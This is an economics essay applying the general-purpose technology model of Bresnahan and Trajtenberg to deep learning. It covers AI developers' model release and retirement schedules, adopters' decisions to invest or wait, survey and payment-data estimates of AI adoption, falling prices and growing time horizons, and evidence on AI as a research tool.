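Bresnahan and Trajtenberg let $\delta$ vary with how much of its development one side can do before the other has finished. If it must leave a fraction $\theta$ until afterwards, the effective delay is $\theta\tau$ instead of $\tau$, and $\delta$ rises to $e^{-r\theta\tau}$. In arm's-length trade with no exchange of technical information, $\theta$ is 1. It falls as the two sides share more information, though probably never to zero.

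Intel's 586 processor is an example. In April 1991, *Business Week* listed it as due in 1992, with two million transistors and at least twice the performance of the 486. It also listed a 686 for 1993 or 1994, probably with sound and video features. Computer makers could start designing around these figures, but they needed the actual chip to test it in different configurations. How much they could do before it arrived depended on how much access Intel gave them to its development process.

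Intel also made other personal computer parts and circuits that weren't profitable in themselves, because making them helped it learn what the next microprocessor should include.

AI developers learn from use in a similar way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral all make coding agents, which are programs that let a model write, run and correct software with little supervision. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build such agents and surveyed 80 more. Most of the interviewees used coding agents to build coding agents, so they ran into the agents' faults as users. Lyu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that its agent, Claude Code, had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026.

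This probably gives developers a good view of what programmers need but a much poorer view of what a hospital or an insurer needs. It also lowers $\theta$ mainly inside the developer's own company. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, finds that model makers can adjust their agents and models together. Outside application builders can write settings for each model, but only the model's maker can retune its agent from its own servers the day a new model comes out.

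### What AI developers announce

Judging by the dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company released five versions of Opus between 5 February and 22 September 2026, about one every two months. OpenAI moved at a similar pace. Its *Changelog* (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol among its general-purpose models on 7 August, and the company released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September (OpenAI, 2026).

Such rapid releases don't make the next version easier to predict, but the formula for $\delta$, taken literally, implies that they create excellent foresight. At an interest rate of 10% a year, $\delta$ is 0.82 for a two-year generation and 0.98 for a two-month generation. The model also assumes that both sides have the same development time, whereas an adopter that needs a year to redesign a procedure will see about six new versions before it finishes.

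Anthropic and OpenAI both publish detailed schedules, but these cover model retirements. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. Requests to a model fail after its retirement date.

A long notice period may still leave little time to prepare. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that GPT-5 would shut down on 11 December. The replacement it now recommends, GPT-6.1 Sol, came out ten weeks before that date. An adopter can also prepare for the wrong model. The automation company Make warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows built on Claude Sonnet 4 would fail after that date, and recommended Sonnet 4.6. A customer who switched on the last day was using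 a superseded model two weeks later, when Sonnet 5 came out.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model does not include the retirement of AI models, because in it adopters' inventions keep working when $z$ changes. Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that this forces users to migrate. In an email to customers, posted on its forum as *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI gave better reliability and simpler model selection as its reasons. These may be good reasons, but adopters have to do the rebuilding.

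In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how adopters cope with shutdowns by searching public code on GitHub for changes that replaced a retired model and matching 3,933 of them to official shutdown dates. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Doubling the notice period was associated with roughly 60% lower odds of a late replacement.

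Notice alone doesn't determine whether adopters replace a model on time. Despite six months' notice, 97% of replacements for one OpenAI preview model were late. Users of that OpenAI service may have planned ahead because they had to rewrite code rather than change a model name. A firm date also seems to matter. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and replacements continued at a nearly constant rate before and after both the original and the new date. By contrast, fixes rose to 25 times their usual number in the week after three of Anthropic's retirements.

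Late replacement isn't always careless. Human coders classed only 40% of the late changes as repairs to a live product. For applications that send a model written instructions, the median change added six lines of code, so waiting until something breaks may be reasonable. For applications built on a fine-tuned model, one given extra training on the adopter's own examples, the median was 693 lines. There were only 62 such applications, but the difference makes sense because a fine-tuned version disappears when the model it was built on is retired. Retirement is therefore most disruptive for the adopters that have invested most in fitting their work to a particular model, which gives other adopters a reason to invest less.

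### Work that the next model makes unnecessary

An adopter can lose its investment even when developers retire nothing. Much adaptation work goes into a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its steps and helps it recover from errors. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares harnesses on software engineering tasks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), the success rate ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 (2025), it ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

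The comparison somewhat exaggerates the narrowing because it covers fewer harnesses for the newer models. Even so, a harness of about 100 lines reached 76.8% with Opus 4.5. A company that had built the best harness for the older model would have fallen well behind a competitor that waited for Opus 4.5 and wrote a harness that short.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesizes that developers now train models to do what the harness used to do, such as searching for the next thing to try and deciding when a result is good enough. If this is right, developers and adopters are duplicating some of each other's work, and adopters could have avoided some of that duplication had they known what the next round of training would target.

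Other adaptation work remains useful as models improve. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026) describes one project removing parts of its harness and another adding session records and recovery systems, which it needs to keep long tasks running however capable the model is. An adopter therefore needs to know which weaknesses the next model will fix, and can't infer that from a general expectation of progress. Lyu and colleagues found that workarounds for an old weakness can even become a hindrance after an update.

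### Do steady trends solve the problem?

If AI improves at a steady rate, adopters can plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. An application builder might design a product slightly beyond what current models can do and expect it to work by the launch date. A developer can also count on growing demand. On this view, $\delta$ is already fairly high, and secrecy about the next release does little harm.

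This is partly right, since firms that expect progress clearly don't behave as if the other side will stop improving. But the trend in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's own main example was unusually steady. They note that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year for more than 25 years, yet they still thought computer makers gained from knowing the details of the 586.

Adopters often depend on specific details that an average trend doesn't predict. For example, Anthropic's October 2026 interface rejects any request that sets "temperature", a common control over how varied a model's answers are. An adopter's software could have failed for this reason even if the adopter had forecast the new models' ability perfectly. Lyu and colleagues describe a subtler problem, in which a provider's update changes how an agent plans and uses tools even though the team building the agent has changed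 nothing.

Steady progress also gives adopters a reason to postpone, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model can't show because adopters must move at every turn.

### When is it sensible to wait?

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait a period and then decide. Deploying earns money at once, but the firm can't recover the cost, and its system captures only a fraction $\rho$ of later improvements in the technology. A pilot costs less and earns nothing directly, but it teaches the firm how to use AI. In this model, faster expected progress makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying when

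$$k_0 \times \Pr(\text{deploying later is profitable}) > \rho\,(k_0 + d)$$

where $k_0$ is the firm's current ability to use AI and $d$ is what it would learn by deploying now. In Tewari's illustrative case, $k_0 = 0.8$ and $d = 0.2$. If $\rho = 0.2$, the condition holds whenever later deployment has more than a 25% chance of being profitable. If $\rho = 0.8$, it can never hold. The paper is purely theoretical, and its author works for a firm that invests in AI companies.

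The two theories disagree about what foresight does because they make different assumptions about $\rho$. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg in effect set it to 1: an adopter's invention works fully with every later version, so the prospect of a better version encourages the adopter to invent now. When $\rho$ is low, the same prospect encourages it to wait. Kim's figures suggest that $\rho$ is high for simple applications, where switching models takes a few lines, and much lower for fine-tuned ones. (Lines of code leave out the time spent on testing, so they probably understate the difficulty in both cases.)

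Delay therefore shows a coordination failure only if the developer and the adopter could both gain from a change. Suppose a redesign would cost an insurer 100 and earn 60 this year. There is an even chance that next year's model will make the redesign obsolete. Otherwise, it will earn another 60. The expected return of 90 is less than the cost, so the insurer waits.

If the developer would gain 5 from the insurer's extra use, the total return is 95, and even a planner would wait. If the developer would gain 15, the total is 105, and waiting is a coordination failure, because the developer could pay the insurer 12 to go ahead and both would be better off. The failure could also arise because the insurer lacks information that the developer has. If the developer already knows that the redesign will survive and can convince the insurer, the insurer expects to earn 120 and goes ahead without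 payment.

There is little evidence that companies are waiting for better models. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecast that companies would delay 25% of their AI spending into 2027, but it attributed the delay to poor returns so far. Idaho Business Review's *Business leaders agree AI is the future* (2025) reports that only 15% of the 1,576 executives in a Forrester survey had seen AI improve their profit margins over the previous year. Executives still expected AI to transform their businesses eventually. A company that postpones spending because its first project lost money may be choosing sensibly, but for a different reason from the one in Tewari's model.

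Financial markets give indirect evidence of this uncertainty. Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, compared US companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. After the release of ChatGPT, the more exposed companies' share prices rose relative to others', but so did their borrowing costs, the expected volatility of their shares and the disagreement among analysts' forecasts. The researchers argue that these companies had gained an option to reorganise but didn't know what it would cost or whether it would work. This is consistent with companies having a reason to wait, though the study doesn't measure how many projects they put off.

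## How widely is deep learning used, and how fast is it improving?

Almost everyone with a smartphone uses deep learning. During the 2010s, large technology companies built it into web search, advertising, photo recognition and speech recognition, and their customers got it without having to adopt anything. Most surveys instead measure the use of "AI", which also covers older statistical methods, or "generative AI", which leaves out most of those earlier applications. A shop that advertises online depends on deep learning to choose who sees its adverts, but its owner may reasonably answer in a survey that the shop doesn't use AI.

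One firm can also have many AI applications. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, separates them into analytical, perceptual and generative types and argues that asking each firm only whether it uses AI hides most of this variety. The surveys therefore understate how far deep learning has spread. They probably capture the use that matters for the theory better, since a firm that doesn't know it uses a technology is unlikely to invent anything that builds on it.

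### Businesses with any use

The broadest count of American businesses using AI comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into groups and asks about 200,000 of them every two weeks whether they used AI in any of their functions during the past two weeks. In the latest results, which Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 25.0% had used it and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months. Actual use was 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

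The rate of AI use is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. For broader sectors, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports early May rates of 39.7% in information, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% nationally. Larger businesses also have higher rates. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six surveys up to early October and found 40.7% for businesses with at least 250 employees and 21 to 24% for those with fewer than 50.

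These rates depend heavily on the wording of the question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out uses such as marketing and accounting. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that the rate rose from about 10% to 17% when the Bureau widened the question. The main European survey also lists eight specific technologies. The St. Louis Fed's researchers had used the pattern in European answers to project a US rate of 34% for use in any function, twice what the new question produced. A list of examples probably reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget.

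The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI. The 25.0% figure probably includes answers to this version, and nobody knows yet whether the new name affects how people answer.

Other sources give much higher rates. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares the Census survey with the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which polls senior executives. In late 2025, 18% of firms in the Census survey used AI, while the executives' answers implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms using it. Allen thinks the gap arises mainly because the two surveys sample and count firms differently. About 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees, but the 0.9% with at least 250 employ 56% of workers, and large firms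 use AI more.

That seems to explain only a small part of the gap between 18% and 78%. Weighting the Census results by employment raises the rate to just 32%, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026), which closes roughly a fifth of the gap. The rest presumably comes from who answers and what they count as use. Senior executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, but they may also feel pressure to say that their firms use AI.

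A third approach uses payment data. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of businesses in an index of more than 85,000 paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data cover only customers of Ramp, a business spending platform, so the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) is too broad when it describes the result as more than half of all businesses. Payment data miss free tools and AI features inside other software, and they include subscriptions that nobody uses.

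### Workers, frequency and depth

The Real-Time Population Survey covers workers instead of firms. Each quarter, researchers question about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 online. The share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026.

This is hard to reconcile with the Census figures. If firms that use AI employ only 32% of workers, at most 32% of workers can be using it at those firms. The two surveys cover slightly different populations, and the Census question covers only a two-week period, but these differences are probably too small to explain the gap. Either some businesses don't know or don't report what their staff are doing, or the online survey attracts too many AI users. The researchers found that their sample matched government surveys well on earnings, industry and working from home, so underreporting by businesses seems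 the likelier explanation.

Many of these workers use AI only occasionally. Allen reports that in November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, 35% had used it in the previous week, and only 12% had used it daily. Executives surveyed by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) in *Firm Data on AI* used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

The best evidence on how deeply workers use AI comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* by Bick, Blandin and colleagues, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis issued in August 2026. The researchers used four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey, covering nearly 14,000 workers. They asked for each worker's occupation, looked up the occupation's ten most important tasks in a Labor Department database, and asked which of these the worker did and which AI regularly helped with. The answers give a rate of AI use for each occupation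 and for each task.

AI use at work is "widespread but shallow", according to a paper that Equitable Growth (2026) published in a shorter version under the same title. In the shorter version's figures, at least a fifth of workers use AI in each of more than 80% of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations. Among workers who do a given task, the share using AI for it exceeds 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks. The highest share is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. In the occupations where AI use is highest, nearly all workers use it, but for different parts of the job.

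Some differences between occupations seem to come more from rules and risks than from what the technology can do. Among medical secretaries, 17% use AI, compared with the 61% predicted from the content of their work, and the researchers cite privacy and the consequences of errors. Figures for single occupations can be unreliable, though. The study reports that 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, but its sample of 14,000 people can't include many of them.

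When a factory moved to unit drive, everyone on the floor worked differently. If only a third of the workers who do a task use AI for it, the employer probably hasn't redesigned the task. The low task rates therefore suggest that most use so far is by individual choice.

| What the figure counts | Who supplied the data | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | Census sample of businesses | Late 2026 | 25% |
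| Businesses that paid for AI during the month | Ramp's customers | September 2026 | 56% |
| Share of the labour force at firms that use AI | Senior executives | November 2025 | 78% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | Adults aged 18 to 64 | May 2026 | 45% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs daily | Adults aged 18 to 64 | November 2025 | 12% |
| Tasks for which more than half of workers use it | Adults aged 18 to 64 | August 2025 to May 2026 | Under 3% |

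### What ChatGPT's records add

A company's usage records don't depend on what people remember or how a survey question is worded, but they cover only that company's customers. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to organisations that manage their employees' accounts centrally. All the researchers work for OpenAI or did the study as its paid contractors. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text the product generated for these customers rose sevenfold. It rose roughly fourfold among organisations that had joined by June 2025, so they accounted for about half of the growth.

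Use began growing faster in early 2026 among old and new customers at the same time, which suggests a common cause such as a better product. If so, adopters were responding to the developer's improvements, as the theory predicts. But use is measured by the volume of text, which would also rise if the models wrote longer answers.

US public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise were typically much larger than those without it, with a median of 2,934 employees compared with 424. They also tended to have spent more on research, and on the sales and administrative costs that economists use as a rough measure of investment in organisation.

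For 1,764 organisations, Chatterji and colleagues could also see users' job titles, though many users had no usable one. Six months after an organisation joined, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of its weekly users on average, executives 9%, and finance and marketing staff about 5% each. These shares can't be converted into adoption rates because the researchers don't know how many engineers or accountants each organisation employs. If engineers are 11% of users, their adoption rate is above the firm's average if they make up 5% of staff, but below it if they make up 30%.

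In a given week, more than half of active users used ChatGPT for help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. Both were among the most common uses in every major industry group. This is good evidence that the technology serves a generic function, and the uses fit generating content at least as well as they fit making predictions.

### Has AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

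Bick, Blandin and Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that 39% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI in August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT launched. (The current version of their series gives 45% for the same month.) Counting from the launch of each technology's first mass-market product, they concluded that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer or the internet.

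According to the researchers quoted in VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*, generative AI spread faster than the personal computer because people adopted it faster at home, probably due to its portability and cost. A household had to buy a computer, whereas ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. The lead is therefore less impressive for use at work, which matters more here. Growth at work has also slowed. The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs reached 33% in the first 21 months after ChatGPT's launch and rose by 12 percentage points in the next 21.

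Counting from a mass-market launch makes adoption look faster for technologies that reached the public late in their development. Deep learning took 12 years to reach its August 2024 level of adoption if we count from the ImageNet contest of 2012, but about four decades if we count from the training methods of the 1980s. For computers, Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, count from the first mass-market personal computers in 1977. Starting with the IBM PC in 1981 would shorten the measured adoption time by four years, and starting with the ENIAC in the mid-1940s would lengthen it by about three decades.

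Electricity spread more slowly than AI if AI's start is dated to either the ImageNet result or the release of ChatGPT. Thomas Edison's first commercial power station in New York opened in 1882, and 27 years later electric motors made up just under 25% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories. AI reached 25% of businesses 14 years after the ImageNet result and four years after ChatGPT.

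But these two figures of 25% measure different things. A factory with one motor and a hundred belt-driven machines would count fully in a survey of whether factories use motors at all, but hardly at all in a measure of motors' share of capacity. The closest equivalent to the capacity measure for AI may be the share of tasks for which most workers use it, which is under 3%. Motors were at a similar stage in 1899, when they had less than 5% of capacity. AI has reached its first users very quickly, but there is much less evidence that it has spread quickly through their work.

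### How fast the models improve

The other trait is continued improvement. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly the price of a given quality falls. They took models' scores on three benchmarks: graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and real software faults. For each model they worked out what it cost to run the whole test at the lowest price on offer, and then estimated

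$$\log p_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 q_i + \beta_2 t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $p_{it}$ is the cost of running the test on model $i$ at time $t$, $q_i$ is the model's score on a transformed scale, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is an error term. The coefficient $\beta_2$ shows how fast the price changes when the score stays the same.

Among the models that offered the best value, the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of computer memory fell by a factor of roughly 1.35 a year over about two decades, calculated from the decline that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg cite. However, the memory figure covers a much longer period, and a general-purpose technology has to keep improving for a long time.

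AI prices have fallen partly because of competition and better chips. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which sell close to cost, and removed the effect of hardware improvements. They found that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, so a given result needs about a third as much computation as it did a year earlier.

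This figure is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the estimate for the science questions, 3.22 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. It also cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The two estimates use different methods and mostly different periods, so their agreement is reassuring. The second also suggests that rapid progress has lasted more than a decade.

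Algorithmic progress may not have been smooth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which today's language models use. The gains were also much smaller for models trained with little computing power. An average gain of threefold a year could therefore come from a few large jumps with slow periods between them, which would make the average less useful to an adopter planning ahead.

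A common measure of what models can do is the time horizon. The evaluation organisation METR estimates how long human experts need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests models on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 in the original data, or grew 3.3-fold a year. After adding new tasks in January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis on LessWrong, estimates even faster growth since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, and Anthropic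 has since replaced it several times.

These estimates are rough for the longest tasks. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the others. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. But even large errors of this kind wouldn't account for all of a sevenfold yearly increase.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They judge that AI appears to have all three traits of a general-purpose technology, and that by some measures its improvement is accelerating. They cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, as a sign that AI already seems to be speeding up research. They also note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

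### What a better model is worth to an adopter

An adopter's gain from falling prices depends on which model it needs. If a model from two years ago was good enough to sort a company's mail, the company can now do the same job for a small fraction of the price, but a company that always needs the best model may see its bill rise. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the leading models on these tests grew by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and generated more text before answering. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per test.

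How fast prices fell also varied widely with model quality. On the science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest. An adopter with simple needs has therefore seen a slower decline than the headline figure suggests, though it was paying less to begin with.

The tests cover science, mathematics and software, which resemble the work of the industries that already use AI most. They are a poor guide to progress in nursing or retail, where a model may need to deal with patients, stock or local rules. Models could get better at programming without giving adopters in those sectors much that is new to build on.

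A time horizon also doesn't measure how much work a model can take over, though it is easy to misread that way. Suppose a task takes an employee four hours and a model has a four-hour horizon, so it succeeds half the time. The employee spends an hour checking the result and does the task by hand if the model has failed. The expected time is one hour plus half of four hours, or three hours, which saves a quarter of the employee's time. If checking takes two hours, the expected time rises to four hours and the model saves nothing.

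## Does deep learning lead the industries that use it to innovate?

An employee who finishes a four-hour task in three has saved an hour but hasn't necessarily invented anything. Suppose a company is considering a research project that would cost 100 and return 90. If a model takes 20 off the company's accounting costs, the project still loses 10, and the company still turns it down. If the model instead cuts the cost of the research to 80, or makes the resulting product worth 110, the company goes ahead. The model is worth buying either way, but it shows innovational complementarity only if it changes the decision about the project. (A company short of cash might spend its accounting savings on research, but any windfall would have that effect.)

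Figures on adoption and time saved mostly can't distinguish between these cases. Better evidence would be new products, new processes, and research that adopters wouldn't have attempted without deep learning.

### Hybrid corn and methods of inventing

Deep learning can also help researchers develop products that contain no deep learning. In a 1957 study of hybrid corn, the economist Zvi Griliches described an earlier technology of this kind, double-cross hybridisation, as "the invention of a method of inventing". As Cockburn and colleagues retell it, plant breeders had concentrated on improving self-fertilisation techniques, which gave them increasingly specialised natural varieties. Double-cross hybridisation, which combines four inbred lines in two rounds of crossing, gave them a repeatable procedure for creating a variety for each locality.

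Many research tools don't lead the industries that use them to innovate. A new material that makes one step of drug research more efficient only lowers the cost of work that chemists were already doing. Lenses, by contrast, not only improved people's eyesight as spectacles but also opened up whole fields of research when they were used in microscopes and telescopes.

A method of inventing may serve one field or many, and a general-purpose technology may or may not change how people do research. Cockburn and colleagues give examples of all four combinations:

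| | Not a method of inventing | Method of inventing |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow use | Industrial robots | Software for functional brain scans; genetically engineered research mice |
| General-purpose | Robots that sense and react, such as self-driving vehicles | Deep learning; optical lenses |

In the one-period model, an adopter's research cost depended only on the technology level $T_a$ it wanted to reach. With a method of inventing, the cost also depends on the quality $z$ of the general-purpose technology, so it becomes $C_a(T_a, z)$. An improvement in $z$ then leads the adopter to invent more if

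$$\frac{\partial^2 \pi_a}{\partial z \, \partial T_a} - \frac{\partial^2 C_a}{\partial z \, \partial T_a} > 0$$

If better technology makes the next step of research cheaper, the cost derivative is negative, so subtracting it strengthens the response. In the earlier example, where the developer takes half of the value, raising $z$ from 0 to 0.1 raises an adopter's $T$ from 0.25 to 0.275. If the improvement also divided research costs by $1+z$, $T$ would rise to about 0.303, roughly twice as large an increase.

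Makers of research tools find it especially hard to get paid for the benefits their tools create. A computer maker buys a processor for every machine it sells, whereas a drug company pays for a model's predictions while it searches for a drug and then pays nothing for each pill it sells. Cockburn and colleagues cite Suzanne Scotchmer's work on inventions that take several stages. A toolmaker with weak rights may never make the tool. If its rights are strong and the two sides can't agree terms in advance, later inventors may hold back for fear of what it will demand. The vertical externality is therefore probably larger for a method of inventing than for an ordinary component.

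### Papers and patents from 1990 to 2015

Cockburn and colleagues tested their claim with what they believed was the first systematic database of AI papers and patents. They searched the Web of Science, an index of academic publications, for AI keywords and sorted 95,840 papers by field. Learning systems accounted for 61% of the papers, robotics for 22% and symbolic systems for 12%. The rest were too general to classify. They also collected 13,615 US patents, with 40% in robotics, 29% in symbolic systems and 28% in learning systems.

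Learning research moved out of computer science and into the fields that could use it, particularly after 2009. Papers that applied learning methods in other fields more than doubled in number over seven years, and came to make up just under half of all AI papers. By the end of 2015, nearly two thirds of AI papers of all kinds were in fields outside computer science.

The researchers also compared the number of papers in each field in 2004–2006 with the number in 2013–2015. The table gives some of their counts, with totals added for the eleven fields outside computer science.

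| Field | Learning | Robotics | Symbolic systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 271 → 970 | 31 → 139 | 35 → 73 |
| Biology | 258 → 600 | 33 → 65 | 93 → 105 |
| Medicine | 231 → 516 | 69 → 83 | 96 → 84 |
| Materials science | 209 → 429 | 36 → 225 | 32 → 101 |
| Economics | 292 → 423 | 10 → 12 | 8 → 10 |
| Mathematics | 417 → 414 | 45 → 80 | 54 → 60 |
| All eleven fields | 2,903 → 5,092 | 1,006 → 1,262 | 673 → 873 |
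| Computer science | 3,889 → 4,582 | 1,431 → 1,322 | 827 → 1,125 |

Outside computer science, learning papers grew by 75%, robotics papers by 25% and symbolic papers by 30%. Much of this contrast comes from telecommunications, where robotics papers fell from 653 to 401. Without that field, robotics papers grew by 144% and learning papers by 79%. But robotics started from 353 papers, and learning added about four times as many. The case for learning therefore rests more on the amount of applied research than on its growth rate.

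The patents show no comparable shift. Robotics still had more patents than learning in 2014, although learning patents had begun to grow faster and patent offices take years to examine applications. About 77% of the patents were in computing categories, so they provide little evidence about inventions in other fields.

The data have other limits. The keywords cover learning methods in general, many of them older and simpler than deep learning. 85.5% of the papers had at least one academic author, so the trend is mainly in university research. An application sector in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's sense, however, has to earn a return on its inventions. And a count of papers shows that researchers tried a method, but not whether it helped them discover more. Cockburn and colleagues called their findings preliminary. They hadn't traced how advances in the technology and in its applications affected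 each other, and thought it was probably far too early to look.

### Is generative AI both kinds of technology?

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about generative AI in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. In the title of their 2025 working paper, they asked whether it was a "light bulb, dynamo, or microscope". An invention like the light bulb raises productivity growth only until everyone has it. The dynamo represents general-purpose technologies, which keep prompting further inventions, and the microscope represents methods of inventing. They conclude that generative AI is probably both a dynamo and a microscope, though they call their evidence suggestive.

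The researchers' examples of further invention include ChatGPT, which gave people a much easier way to use models that OpenAI already had. Other examples are assistants inside office software, Nvidia's tools for connecting AI to robots, and agents that book medical appointments and submit insurance claims. These products are new, but AI developers or other large technology companies made many of them. The coordination argument is about invention by hospitals, banks and factories, for which the evidence is weaker. In case studies of the information, healthcare, finance and electricity industries, two of the researchers found companies in all four experimenting with AI to cut costs, with some disappointing results.

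Baily and colleagues also cite a 2024 observation by Bresnahan that counts against the third trait. Companies had adopted earlier forms of AI mainly where they could benefit with little further invention, as in firms that had been highly digital since their founding. If generative AI spreads in the same way, it could be widely used for some time with little co-invention.

As a method of inventing, generative AI could improve several parts of research. It can fill in missing or blurred data, such as parts of an image of a distant galaxy, based on what it has learned from similar data. It can analyse large collections of text that social scientists could hardly study before. Simulations of a patient or a machine, called "digital twins", may let smaller organisations do research that used to need a large one. Models can also draft grant applications and literature reviews, though Baily and colleagues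 leave open whether this saves time after researchers edit the drafts.

The indicators are indirect. US patents related to AI rose by about 50% from 2018 and stayed at that level from 2019, several years before ChatGPT. These patents cover inventions in AI, so they don't measure how many inventions were made with it, which is what a method of inventing should increase. In 2023, around 60 public companies a quarter began mentioning AI near words such as "research" or "discover" in their conference calls. That is a small number, and some executives may have been telling investors what they wanted to hear. Anthropic's usage data are more direct. Scientists use its Claude models far more than their share of employment would suggest, but heavy use doesn't show that AI changed what they discovered.

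In *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025) similarly find that generative AI has "considerable potential" to qualify as one. They expect large productivity gains to come mainly through the innovations it prompts in other industries. According to a summary by the marketing news site PPC Land, they counted 32,780 generative AI patent applications in software between 2000 and 2023, 5,994 in life and medical sciences and 1,420 in banking and finance. Patents published in 2018 had been cited in 34 fields of technology, including transport and medical devices. This is good evidence that inventors in many fields build on generative AI, though the much larger number of applications in software suggests that most of them still work close to the technology itself.

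### How scientists use AI

The best recent evidence on AI as a method of inventing comes from scientific research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey of US and UK scientists with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They reported saving almost seven hours a week on average and put most of that time back into research.

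The inventory may be the strongest sign of downstream invention, because somebody had to build each specialised model for a particular scientific purpose, such as predicting protein structures or forecasting the weather. Scientists used these models about as much as coding assistants. They used language models for coding, general analysis and writing, and specialised models for predictions and data within their discipline. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model are complements, so progress in one should make the other more useful.

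Much of scientists' everyday use of AI looks more like speeding up existing work than innovating. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (Hermle, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), it found that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they say are hardest.

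Scientists also use AI to decide what to study. Liao and colleagues found that those exploring a new direction often ask ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. Once they have a specific question, they usually supply the idea themselves and ask for help refining it. Using AI to choose what to study is closer to a change in method, since the model affects which research gets done.

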